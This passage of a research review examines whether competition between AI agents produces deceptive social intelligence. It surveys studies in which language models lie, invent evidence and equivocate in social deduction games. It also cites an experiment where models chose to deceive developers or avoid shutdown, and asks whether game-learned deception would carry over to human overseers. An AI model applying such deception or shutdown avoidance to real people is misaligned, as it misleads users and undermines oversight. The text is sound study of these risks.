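and an imposter's was the negative of this. If a message lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.3 for each of three crewmates, *B* fell by 0.6, which counted against a crewmate and in favour of an imposter. The imposters' deception was learned, but the designers rewarded it directly instead of waiting for it to emerge from winning.

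The crewmates and imposters took turns training against earlier versions of each other. Imposters accused other players and imitated the way crewmates talked, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. Untrained imposters did the same to a lesser degree when they faced strong crewmates, so training strengthened a tactic the language model already used.

The crewmates also learned to lie. They often invented evidence against the real imposter, because convincing messages earned more reward than accurate ones. They were lying to their own teammates, so this kind of deception can arise without a conflict of interests, as long as agents are rewarded for changing what others believe.

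Competition did not always improve conversation. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the imposter. To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues stopped one crewmate from learning, so the others could not rely on a private convention.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, first rewarded one model only for winning. Its role changed from game to game, and the other players did not learn. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, where villagers look for hidden wolves, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, which involves secret teams, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

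Only the Assassin role clearly improved in Avalon. The Assassin can win at the end by identifying a particular opponent, which depends on reading other players rather than deceiving them. The trained Assassin said very little during the game and focused on the final guess.

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded deception in One Night Werewolf. Each model played the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the werewolf does. It earned a reward when the others voted for an innocent player of its choice. All five models they trained became better at this, though two only slightly. This is the clearest case of learned verbal deception among these studies, because the researchers compared each model's success early and late in training. But the other players did not learn, so the Minion never faced listeners who had become more suspicious.

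### Models assigned a deceptive role

In most studies of social deduction, the agents aren't trained on the game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) use a sandbox based on *Among Us*, in which language models receive the rules and their objectives but no instruction to lie. Models assigned the role of impostor still deceive the others. The prompt elicits this deception, since the role gives the models a reason to mislead and they learned how to do so in earlier training.

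Agents prompted to deceive can do so without strictly lying. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with copies of the language model Llama 3.2. Impostors mostly equivocated, making vague or hedged statements that they could defend later, and rarely said anything plainly false. They were more deceptive under social pressure, but greater deception was not reliably linked to winning.

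Impostors won most of the games anyway, largely because they only had to avoid being singled out, while the crew had to agree on the right suspect. Crews that discussed more did no better unless they also voted someone out. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that the vagueness reflects a conflict between training to be truthful and the demands of the game. That is plausible, but they tested only one family of models.

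Text-based games may also miss the most useful kinds of deception. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of Among Us in the three-dimensional world of Minecraft, again with models that had not trained on the game. Successful impostors pretended to do tasks, followed victims, killed when nobody was watching and then fled. Winning models differed from losing ones more clearly in how much they acted like ordinary crewmates than in what they said, although some successful models relied heavily on lies. The designers gave agents a full map because impostors limited to a first-person view killed nobody in ten games.

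Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared prompted deception with human deception. They had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia, with two mafia members among ten players. A second model, GPT-4-Turbo, read transcripts of these games and of 28 human games without seeing the players' roles, and guessed who the mafia were:

| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detector named at least one mafia member | 52% | 59% |
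| Random guessing would name at least one | 38% | 40% |
| Detector named both mafia members | 8% | 13% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people, but the evidence is thin. The 111 transcripts from model games and 87 from human games include the same games cut off after different days, and even if all the transcripts were independent, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The result reversed for games that reached the fourth day, where the detector named at least one mafia member in 78% of the model games and 62.5% of the human ones.

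The models also averaged 110 words per message, compared with six for people, so the detector may have had trouble with long, repetitive transcripts rather than with good lies. The detector was itself a language model. A better test would have people and models play together and ask the human players to identify the mafia.

### Do deceiving and detecting improve together?

If the Machiavellian dynamic applies to deception, deceivers and detectors should improve together. Sarkar and colleagues came closest to testing this, because both sides learned. Before training, crewmates won less than 20% of their games against a fixed imposter. After several rounds of training against imposters that also learned, their win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

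A stable win rate doesn't show whether either side was still improving. The crewmates were already fairly strong after the first round, when they had trained only against an imposter that did not learn, so there is little sign that the two sides drove each other to improve over many rounds.

Zhang and colleagues measured the two abilities separately, by training models either to identify wolves in Werewolf or to redirect votes as the Minion:

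| Model | Score for identifying wolves, before → after | Increase in votes for the Minion's chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% → 65% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47% → 65% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% → 44% | 2.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 29% → 50% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 29% → 38% | 28.7% |

Every model improved at both deceiving and detecting deception, but the gains in the two abilities did not rise together. DeepSeek-7B improved most at deceiving and least at detecting. Because each ability was trained separately, these figures cannot show whether practising one also improves the other.

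Zhang and colleagues trained all the villagers in nine-player Werewolf together, rewarding them for identifying roles and influencing votes. The villagers' win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. They then won between 72% and 96% of games against wolves played by nine different models, so detection can evidently far outperform deception when only the detectors learn.

Studies of prompted models conflict on whether skill at deceiving goes with skill at detecting deception. An earlier post on *Among Us* suggested that the most advanced models win more because they are better at deceiving, not at detecting. Ahn and colleagues found that models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates. But winning as a crewmate involves navigating and completing tasks as well as catching liars, so their result may reflect general ability.

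Costa and Vicente separated these abilities in their small version of Mafia, again with prompted models. Their formula for the probability *p* that the culprit, or mafioso, wins is

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

where *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. With *m* − *d* = 1, the mafioso wins 73% of games if *v* is 1 and 88% if *v* is 2. A more responsive villager is thus easier to fool when the liar argues better than the detective. The formula predicted the results of held-out combinations of models well, and no model was best in all three roles.

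None of these studies shows deceivers and detectors driving each other to lasting improvement. Researchers could test for this as Tseng and colleagues did in Go, by training both sides and then matching deceivers from late in training against detectors from early in training, and early deceivers against late detectors.

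## Does this behaviour meet primatologists' criteria for tactical deception?

Some of it does. An impostor's false alibi in Among Us fits the primatologists' definition well, a poker bluff is a borderline case, and locking ramps away in hide-and-seek does not fit at all. The definition covers only what an act achieves, so an agent can meet it without understanding what its rival knows or believes. Checking for that understanding takes further tests, which are much easier to run on programs than on wild animals.

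### What the definition requires

A young male baboon had attacked a juvenile, and several adults came running towards him, calling aggressively. He stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley, as baboons do when they notice a predator or another troop. The adults stopped and looked too, and did not attack him. Observers with binoculars could see nothing there.

Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, collected 75 possible cases of this kind, many of them through a questionnaire sent to 115 primatologists. Their definition breaks down into four parts:

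1. The act belongs to the agent's normal repertoire. Baboons often stare into the distance.
2. The act usually means something honest, in this case that there is something to look at.
3. Another individual is likely to misread it.
4. The agent gains.

An earlier version also required the deceptive use to be rare and the victim to be familiar. Whiten and Byrne dropped both conditions after other scientists criticised them. They also removed the word "honest", because it is odd to call an animal honest for not looking at something it hasn't noticed. The second part is still worth checking, because a rival can't misread an act that has no usual meaning.

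"Tactical" means the agent can use the act deceptively or not, depending on the situation. This distinguishes tactical deception from camouflage, which an animal can't switch off.

Whiten and Byrne sorted the cases into five broad classes. The first, concealment, includes hiding food, keeping quiet and not looking at something desirable. The second is distraction, as in the young baboon's stare. The third is creating an image, in which an animal gives a false impression of itself. A chimpanzee that had hurt his hand in a fight hobbled for nearly a week, but only where his opponent could see him. The other two classes involve a third party. An animal can use one companion as a tool against another, as when a young baboon screamed near an adult female who was feeding and a male drove the female away. It can also deflect a threat onto a "fall guy".

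These criteria do not require an intention to deceive. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* argues that even human behaviour is deceptive if, and only if, its function is to mislead. This definition excludes accidents without requiring evidence of what the deceiver was thinking. It can also be applied to trained agents, because an act has this function if training reinforced it because it misled rivals.

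### Five cases

| Case | Normal act? | Usual honest meaning? | Rival likely to misread it? | Agent gains? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders lock ramps away | Yes, they also lock boxes | None | No, the ramp really is out of use | Yes | Not deception |
| Poker bluff | Yes, betting | A strong card | Partly, since rivals expect some bluffs | Yes, if the rival folds | Borderline |
| Robots keep dark near food | Yes, the light can be on or off | Light once showed where food was | Partly, since rivals mainly lose information | Yes | Borderline concealment |
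| Impostor's false alibi | Yes, saying where it was | A true report, when the model plays a crewmate | Yes, if crewmates believe it | Yes, if it avoids a vote against it | Deception |
| False cooperator | The model specifies no act | Willingness to cooperate | Yes, by assumption | Yes, if enough others cooperate | Deception by assumption |

One useful check for deception is whether the behaviour would still work against a rival that knew all the relevant facts. A locked ramp would still stop a seeker with that knowledge, but a false alibi would not fool a crewmate who had it.

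Hiding can be deceptive even though the rules of hide-and-seek reward it, but staying out of sight is not always misleading. One female baboon spent 20 minutes edging two metres to a rock, where she groomed a young male out of the group leader's view. The leader could see her back and the top of her head, so he could easily have thought she was just resting. A hider behind a wall doesn't mislead the seekers in this way, because every round has hiders for them to find.

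Everyone at a poker table expects bluffs, so it is less clear whether anyone misreads them. In Kuhn's three-card game, the second player's best strategy after a pass is to bet every time with a 3 and a third of the time with a 1. If the first player holds a 2, the other card is equally likely to be a 1 or a 3, and the probability that a bet is a bluff is

(1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/4

Calling costs one unit and wins the three units already in the pot if the bet is a bluff. A quarter of such bets are bluffs, so the average profit from calling is ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0, the same as from folding. A first player who knows this is unsure of the opponent's card but has no false belief about how often such bets are bluffs. A bluff more clearly misleads a first player who underestimates how common bluffing is.

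Frequent bluffing can still be deception, however. Whiten and Byrne accepted that false signals can be frequent if ignoring a true one might be fatal. An animal may do well to react to every alarm call even if it knows many are false.

When Mitri and colleagues' robots kept their lights off near food, they mostly withheld information rather than giving a false signal. Whiten and Byrne count withholding information as concealment. One of their cases is a gorilla that apparently noticed an edible vine, groomed herself until the others had passed, and then climbed to get it. But if a robot keeps its light off near food whether or not a rival is present, its behaviour is closer to camouflage. The robots in the 2007 experiment that lit up far from food and drew others there are a clearer case of deception.

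An impostor has something to hide in every game, so there is no honest baseline for it in the same role. The best comparison is with the same model playing a crewmate. Ahn and colleagues identified 23 kinds of deceptive act by impostors and matched them to Whiten and Byrne's classes. They classed a false alibi as creating an image, a kill timed to avoid witnesses as concealment, and a counter-accusation as deflection.

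Ahn and colleagues also had evidence that primatologists lack, because the impostors wrote private notes on the purpose of many of their actions. But these notes may not describe what actually produced the actions. In half of the impostor set-ups the researchers compared, the prompt also included explanations of deceptive tactics and worked examples, and an alibi copied from an example hardly belongs to the agent's own repertoire.

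McNally and Jackson define the false cooperators in their model as deceivers. The model specifies how much concealment reduces a deceiver's payoff and how likely it is to succeed, but it does not include any specific act that a partner could misread. Some of the neural networks that McNally, Brown and Jackson evolved are more concrete examples, because they cooperated at first and then defected. But a partner that just copies its opponent's last move does not interpret anything, so it is hard to say that it has been misled.

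Meeting the definition is also weak evidence of intelligence. In McNally and Jackson's comparison of primate species, relative neocortex size had no clear independent effect on how often a species deceived.

### Reading minds or reading behaviour?

In 1894 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed that scientists should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's levels of intentionality help scientists apply this rule, known as Morgan's canon. At level zero, an animal reacts without beliefs or desires. At the first level, it has beliefs and desires, but not about other minds. The young baboon wants the adults to stop, and expects staring to stop them. At the second level, he wants them to believe that a predator is near. At the third, he wants them to believe that he believes it. The sociologist John Baldwin, responding to Whiten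 and Byrne, pointed out that ordinary learning might be enough to explain such behaviour. If an animal happens to mislead another and benefits, it is likely to repeat the act.

Scientists have the same disagreement about whether apes read minds or only behaviour. In a well-known experiment, two chimpanzees faced each other with food between them, and the lower-ranking one got more when some of the food was hidden from the dominant one. The lower-ranking chimpanzee may have known what its rival could see, but the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that in cases like this an animal may only be tracking lines of sight, much as a hunter can stay downwind of its prey without thinking about the prey's mind. Whiten and Byrne reply that if an animal adjusts to another's attention across many different positions of the eyes, head and body, a single representation of attention would be a simpler explanation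 than a long list of rules. In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, the records that suggest an understanding of others' intentions are mainly of great apes, but the dispute remains unresolved.

### What researchers can do with a program

Whiten and Byrne used the example of a computer program to explain what they were looking for. They would credit the program with second-order intentionality if it worked out what its user knows, believes and wants, but would call it a trick if it produced the same conversation from a set of if-then rules.

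Experiments on monkeys can only partly distinguish behaviour that serves to deceive from deception that involves understanding others' beliefs. The Scientist's *Can monkeys mislead* reports that capuchins gave false alarm calls that let them feed more freely. They called more often when the bananas were on one or two platforms, where competition was greater, than when they were on three or more. This suggests that the calls serve to deceive, but not that the callers understand they are creating a false belief.

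With artificial agents, four further tests are possible:

- Researchers can save a situation and replay it with the audience removed. If a robot keeps just as dark when it is alone with the food, it has a rule about food and not about rivals.

- They can change only what the rival can see. The psychologist Gordon Gallup suggested something similar for baboons, which was to blindfold a dominant male and watch how a subordinate behaved around food. But two encounters between live baboons are never identical in every other respect.

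- They can count every honest use of the same act. Few field observers have such complete records.

- They can alter the information about the rival inside the agent's network and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

A case reported by the gorilla researcher Dian Fossey shows why it matters how often an animal uses a behaviour honestly. A gorilla spent about 40 minutes building six nests, apparently as cover for moving closer to an infant. Humphrey was sceptical because he had seen Fossey herself build fake nests when she wanted to approach a group. Whiten and Byrne replied that she might have learned the trick from a gorilla, but they agreed that the story is weak evidence of deception unless someone knows how many nests that gorilla usually built.

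### A test for false alibis

Researchers could combine the four tests to study an impostor in Among Us. Suppose the impostor enters a storage room and kills someone while another player, Blue, is in the corridor outside.

1. Have the same model play several hundred games as a crewmate, and record how often it misstates where it has been. Language models make mistakes, so this shows how many false statements to expect when there is no reason to lie.

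2. Save a game just before the impostor enters the room, and make two versions of what follows. In one, Blue has a clear view of the impostor going in. In the other, a closed door blocks the view. Blue is equally far away in both, and the impostor can see whether the door is closed.

3. Run 200 meetings from each version and count how often the impostor denies having been in the room. The effect of Blue's view is

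   *D* = P(denial | Blue could not see) − P(denial | Blue could see)

If the impostor denies it 80% of the time when Blue could not see and 30% when Blue could, *D* is 50 percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference larger than about 10 points.

4. Repeat both versions, but remove Blue before the meeting and before Blue can tell anyone what happened. If *D* stays the same, the impostor is reacting to having been in view, rather than to what a listener could contradict.

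5. Block Blue's view in ways that the model has not met in training, such as with a stack of crates. A rule that applies only to doors would now fail.

6. Find the internal activity that differs between the two versions, and swap it. If the impostor's alibi changes to suit the other version, information about Blue's view is guiding the lie.

The fifth step also addresses a problem Dennett raised. A trick that works once may be luck, and one an animal repeats many times may be habit. A tactic that changes to suit new circumstances is better evidence of intelligence.

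An impostor that passed this test would be adjusting its lies to what a particular listener had seen, which is more than the definition requires. Bennett's objection would still apply, because the impostor might be tracking only lines of sight. A harder version of the test would give Blue a false belief. For example, the impostor could walk into the laboratory while Blue was watching, then leave unseen by another door. If it told the meeting that it had stayed in the laboratory, but only when Blue was present to hear the claim, it would be exploiting Blue's false belief, or at least where Blue had last seen it.

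The model might have learned to lie this way from human writing. To find out whether competition produced this ability instead, researchers would have to test the model before and after it trained against other players.

### Food that a rival can see

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran something close to the second test. They turned the chimpanzee experiment into a small grid world with one piece of food, a dominant agent that stayed still, and a subordinate that learned by trial and error. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018) explains that this kind of contest is easy to set up for artificial agents because the goal of getting food is clear.

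The subordinate gained 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant could not see and lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant could see. The dominant could see only what was in front of it. To choose correctly, the subordinate therefore had to combine the dominant's position, the direction the dominant was facing and the position of the food.

The best agent ate the food in 93% of cases where the dominant could not see it, and left it alone in 99% of cases where the dominant could. This agent saw and moved relative to its own position. A network given a fixed, map-like view learned more quickly to judge whether the dominant could see the food, but agents with that view were worse at acting on this information.

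This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to act on what another can see, but not that the agent has a general understanding of seeing. The agent trained for at least 200,000 games from about 26,000 possible starting positions, so it had probably encountered nearly all the test positions before. There were also no obstacles, so a rule such as "eat only food that is behind the dominant" would have been enough. Labash and colleagues call this "level 0" perspective taking, because children and chimpanzees can pass comparable tests without training on them.

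The subordinate did not deceive anyone either, because the dominant never acted and the penalty for eating in its view was part of the reward. Testing the agent with screens that it had not met in training would show whether it had learned more than a simple rule about direction. A dominant that could move and learn would give it a rival to mislead.

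## How does training agents against each other differ from primate social evolution?

Even when both agents move and learn, their contest differs greatly from life in a baboon troop. Some differences make the artificial test too easy, because agents can acquire an ability without the trade-offs an animal would face, or for reasons unrelated to rivalry. The most important differences make it too hard, because they remove conditions in which outwitting companions would be useful. Agents often face copies of themselves, rarely know their opponents as individuals, and hardly ever have to choose an ally.

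### Gradients and genes

Reinforcement learning usually relies on gradient descent, which works out how a small change in each of the network's settings would affect the result and adjusts the settings accordingly. Natural selection changes brains only indirectly, by making some of the genes that build them more common than others.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that evolution and gradient descent find different solutions. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, so evolution strongly favours simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made them genuinely friendly were a simple way to look that way. The genome had no room for a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate patterns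 in a model, so it needs a general solution less.

If this is right, results from training would overstate how readily competition produces tricks and understate how readily it produces general intelligence. This account fits the Go programs that learned to stop particular attacks without learning the general idea behind them. But it is still a conjecture, and gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions too.

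Training also speeds up Humphrey's ratchet, because a copy of a network starts with everything the original learned, whereas a young baboon inherits its mother's genes but not her experience. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and training to an animal's learning within its lifetime. On this view, hide-and-seek is evidence about what animals learn among rivals, rather than about which brains evolution would favour. That is a good reason not to treat a training run as a small-scale history of a species. But the Machiavellian dynamic only requires that improvements last and that rivals have to deal with them, and both can happen in training.

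### Thinking for free

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body but uses 20% of its daily energy, according to *From fossils to mind*. In childhood, when connections form fastest, it uses more than 60% of the body's resting energy. Animals can't cut the brain's energy supply during a famine. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* notes that interrupting this supply generally does lasting damage, so the available food may limit brain size however demanding an animal's social life is.

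Most trained agents have a network of fixed size and incur no penalty for using it. This makes the test too easy, because they can learn any trick that raises their reward even slightly, whereas an animal's trick has to be worth the brain tissue it requires. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, the drawbacks of larger brains eventually stopped learning ability from rising, and in González-Forero's they prevented arms races from producing stable brains of human size. Selection in González-Forero's model favoured more mature egg follicles, which determine fertility, and brain size increased only because the two were linked in development.

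A fixed size can also make the test too hard, since a network that runs out of capacity can't grow. McNally and colleagues avoided both problems by letting networks inherit their size and reducing their fitness for each neuron, but their networks had at most 20 neurons.

### Playing against copies

When agents share a policy, each one's rivals are copies of itself. *HyperMARL* (2024) describes policy sharing as the most common arrangement in multi-agent training and notes that it often limits how varied the agents' behaviour becomes. Liu and colleagues chose it for SPIRAL partly to save memory.

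In an extreme case, an agent that plays itself learns nothing. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves this for one naive form of self-play in a zero-sum game. The model writes a single answer that contains a strategy for each side, and the training method scores that answer once for each side:

1. If the answer earns *r* for one side, it earns −*r* for the other.
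2. The method divides each score by σ, the spread of scores in the group, which gives *r*/σ and −*r*/σ.
3. Each score pushes the network to make the answer more or less likely. Because it is the same answer both times, the pushes are equal and opposite, and they cancel.

Most self-play avoids this. In the usual version, which *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes, the prompt specifies which side the model is playing, and each side produces its own moves.

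An agent trained against copies of itself can predict them by working out what it would do, so it has little need to learn about anyone else. Biological clones would also have little reason to compete. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that as kinship increases within groups of social mammals, aggression, reciprocity and coalitions become less common, and brains become smaller. Training keeps copies in conflict by giving them opposite rewards, but it doesn't give them the different habits that would make them worth learning about. Overall, this makes training against copies too hard a test of the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis.

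### Strangers and acquaintances

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish two kinds of social life. In "collective living", individuals affect each other mainly by being close together, and it doesn't matter who is who. Collective living is enough to produce crowding and arms races. In social relationships, individuals treat each other differently depending on who they are and what has happened between them, so they can return favours, form coalitions and cheat selectively. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues place Machiavellian selection in this second kind of social life.

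Most of the training experiments belong to the first kind. The clams competed for space, and the hide-and-seek players met in a new arena each game with no record of earlier ones. Agents in these experiments can't acquire a bad reputation or retaliate for past treatment. If they fail to develop much social intelligence, the reason may be that they had no lasting relationships with other agents.

Oxytocin and other chemicals released during nursing, touch and grooming also help primates form bonds, which Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say reduces the mental effort of managing relationships. Agents without an equivalent have a harder task because they have to learn relationships from scratch.

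In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) gave agents only what they needed to form relationships. Six agents, each with its own network, were repeatedly paired at random to play Chicken, in which each player chooses "hawk" or "dove". A hawk facing a dove gets the highest payoff, but two hawks each get the lowest. The payoffs are ranked in the same order as in the snowdrift game. Each agent observed only which opponent it was facing.

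The agents developed pecking orders. In each pair, one agent came to play hawk and the other dove. If the subordinate played hawk, both suffered, so the dominant agent enforced the ranking by continuing to play hawk. Across 300 populations, Rachum and colleagues counted 248 different hierarchies, of which only 17 contained a cycle. The ranks were arbitrary, since the agents all learned in the same way, but they were stable once formed.

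To test whether recognition mattered, the researchers sometimes replaced the opponent's identity with a random one. The more often they did this, the weaker the dominance relationships became. This is strong evidence that the agents needed to tell each other apart, because nothing else changed.

Hierarchies could also outlast most of their members. Rachum and colleagues put two experienced agents into a group with four untrained ones. A median of 80% of the newcomers' relationships with each other then matched those in the original group, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A newcomer that had to yield to both veterans probably became more likely to yield in general.

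The agents' hierarchies resembled those of real animals in some ways. In groups of 12 agents, as in groups of 12 male mice, cycles were least common at the top and bottom of the ranking. But Rachum and colleagues chose the learning rate that made the agents' hierarchies most similar to the mice's, so the match is less impressive than it looks.

The experiment shows that recognition can produce a social structure nobody designed, but this requires very little intelligence. Each agent only has to learn one habit for each of five opponents, which hens can also do. Recognition can even reduce the need to think about others. When Weis and colleagues told their agents whom they were facing, the agents no longer had to work this out and ended up defecting. Knowing who a rival is probably helps produce Machiavellian intelligence only when the agent still has to discover what that rival is like.

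### Choosing sides

When two baboons fight, a third may step in and has to decide which one to support. Chess and two-player poker have no third parties, and in team games such as hide-and-seek the designers choose the teams.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues added a third player in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020). In their Gifting game, each player starts with five chips of its own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins 1 point, and players who tie for first share it.

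If all three players throw their chips away, each gets a third of a point. If two of them swap chips, they beat the third and get half a point each. But either of the two would do better by accepting a gift and giving nothing back, so an alliance depends on trust. In 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, one player's fixed strategy could put the other two in such a dilemma.

Standard reinforcement learning agents never formed an alliance and quickly learned to throw everything away. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that returned every gift, its partner learned to give. Agents also formed alliances when they could sign binding contracts, and two agents with this ability consistently beat a third without it. Contracts that carried a fine for breaking them also worked, but only after the researchers had forced the agents to sign some during training.

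Hughes and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning can't create the reciprocity that alliances need. Weis and colleagues later obtained cooperation without contracts by training agents against varied partners, so the conclusion may apply only to agents that learn solely from each other. But their game had only two players, so the agents didn't have to choose an ally.

Leaving out third parties makes the test too hard, because it removes much of what Machiavellian intelligence is supposed to be for. With three players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a particular result, since the other two may join forces.

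### Rewards and reproduction

In primate evolution, whichever behaviour leaves more descendants spreads, whether that is outwitting rivals, helping relatives or feeding somewhere else. In training, a designer decides what counts as winning, and an agent rewarded only for beating an opponent has no such alternatives. This makes the test of Machiavellian intelligence too easy to pass, because the designer has already ensured that outwitting others is rewarded. It is easier still when the reward is for deception itself, as it was for the imposters in Among Us.

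One way to narrow the gap is to reward agents for the success of their relatives as well as their own, which biologists call inclusive fitness. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent a string of artificial genes. If *h* is the share of genes that two agents have in common, an agent's reward from a game is

its own payoff + *h* × the other agent's payoff

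Suppose that an agent loses *c* by cooperating and its partner gains *b*. If *h* is the fraction of genes they share, cooperation changes the agent's reward by *hb* − *c*, so it is worthwhile when *h* is greater than *c*/*b*. This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives. If *b* is twice *c*, for example, an agent should cooperate only with those that share more than half its genes.

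Rosseau and colleagues tested this in two sets of prisoner's dilemmas:

- In one, 64 agents with different genes all played each other. They could recognise opponents but couldn't see their genes. They learned to cooperate with those related closely enough to satisfy Hamilton's rule. When they received only their own payoffs, they all defected.

- In the other, agents couldn't tell opponents apart, but lived in communities of eight with identical genes. Cooperation was more common when agents had fewer connections outside their community.

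These results follow almost directly from the reward. The designers rewarded agents for their relatives' payoffs, so the agents learned to value them. The results show that agents can learn whom to help, but not that kinship makes agents cleverer.

Rosseau and colleagues plan to put such agents in a version of Neural MMO where they can reproduce and mutate. They expect an arms race of strategies. *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*, the 2022 version of the work, had already predicted this, but it is still untested. Kinship could also draw third parties into conflicts. If A shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, but B and C share only 20% with each other, then A might try to make peace between them or help one wipe out the other.

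*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had earlier used a similar reward, and its agents learned to survive and reproduce, but Rosseau and colleagues don't think the paper clearly showed social behaviour beyond fixed teams.

Researchers can also evolve agents without a reward. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), simulated agents lived and reproduced as long as they had enough energy, and passed their neural networks to their offspring. They evolved to feed their young. Parents could recognise their own offspring, but relatives' tendency to stay near each other mattered more. This method is much closer to natural selection than training with a reward, though so far it has produced parental care rather than scheming.

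### Starting with human writing

Language models start with an advantage that no primate had, because their training data includes human accounts of lying, bargaining and betrayal, as well as research on the games that scientists use to test the models. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament in which language models did as well as the best of 240 established strategies, and sometimes better. The models may have worked out how to play, but they may also have learned from decades of writing about strategies such as tit-for-tat.

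What a model reads can change what it does. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model that differed only in what they read about AI. They then gave each version a series of situations with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but useful to the AI, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown:

| Training text | Harmful choices, situations covered by the added stories | Harmful choices, other situations |
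|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

None of these models had competed with anyone. Adding stories of bad behaviour to the training text had a small effect, and no effect in situations the stories didn't cover. Removing discussion of AI and adding good examples each made a large difference. These results come from multiple-choice answers, which are not the same as behaviour in a contest. Still, a language model may deceive its rivals because of the text it was trained on, even if it learned nothing from competing.

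Language models don't copy every human response to status. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that they gave partners little extra influence for high-status characteristics unrelated to the task, although a more capable model deferred less when told it was senior.

Deception is far too easy a test of the hypothesis when the agents are models trained on human writing. That writing is partly a product of the social intelligence whose origin the hypothesis is meant to explain, so the models start with the ability that competition is supposed to produce. Some of the studies of deception compared a model before and after it competed. This comparison shows what competition added, but it can't show that competition would have produced the ability from nothing.

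### Does a model need to copy its target?

A simulation can leave out a great deal if it includes the mechanism in question. One that copied everything about primate evolution would be as hard to understand as the original. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that climate scientists and physicists also use simulations to find the causes of things they can't experiment on. The model of brain growth they discuss contains only females, which reproduce without mating and have the same chance of survival at every age, yet its results match many features of human evolution.

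This is a good reply, but González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also require a model to make numerical predictions that researchers can check against real data. Training experiments hardly ever make such predictions, which is one reason they can't settle what happened in primates.

Training agents with gradients instead of genes preserves the Machiavellian feedback loop, although it may affect how general the resulting abilities are. The loop also persists when computation uses none of an agent's resources, but this removes the limit on it, so such an experiment can't show how far the process would otherwise go. A reward chosen by the designer can test what happens once rivalry is advantageous, but not whether it is advantageous in the first place.

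Playing against copies, anonymity and fixed sides affect the feedback loop between social competition and intelligence, because they determine whether an agent gains by understanding its companions or can do just as well by learning a strong general strategy. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' account suggests that lasting relationships are the most important thing missing, because reputations, favours and coalitions all depend on them. Training on human writing raises a different problem, since it can produce the same behaviour without that feedback loop.

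### A closer test

Researchers could combine the best parts of these experiments. Perhaps two dozen agents, each with its own network, would live together long enough to remember how others had treated them. They would compete for food, but could also share it, watch other agents' disputes and join in. Nothing would enforce their promises, and any agent could leave the group. Those with enough energy would reproduce, and their offspring would inherit a network that could be slightly larger or smaller. Larger networks would use more energy. The networks would start out random, so the agents could not have learned their behavior from human writing.

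The comparison groups would matter as much as the world itself:

| Group | What changes | If it does as well as the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled identities | Agents can't reliably recognise each other | Knowing individuals isn't necessary |
| Frozen rivals | The other agents never improve | The feedback loop isn't necessary |
| No third parties | Agents can't see or join others' disputes | Coalitions aren't necessary |
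| No rivals | Food is equally hard to get, but for physical reasons | Social competition isn't necessary |

After many generations, researchers would measure the size of the networks and test how well agents from every group deal with unfamiliar agents and solve problems alone. If the hypothesis is right, the full version should produce the largest networks and the best results with unfamiliar agents. If its agents were also the best at solving problems alone, that would be evidence that social competition can produce general intelligence.

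## Would agents that learned to deceive other AIs also deceive human overseers?

They might, but no published experiment seems to have trained a model to deceive its rivals in a game and then tested its honesty elsewhere. The closest studies suggest that the skills an agent uses to mislead an AI can also work on people. Whether an agent would use them on people seems to depend on how its training presented the deception and what it would gain.

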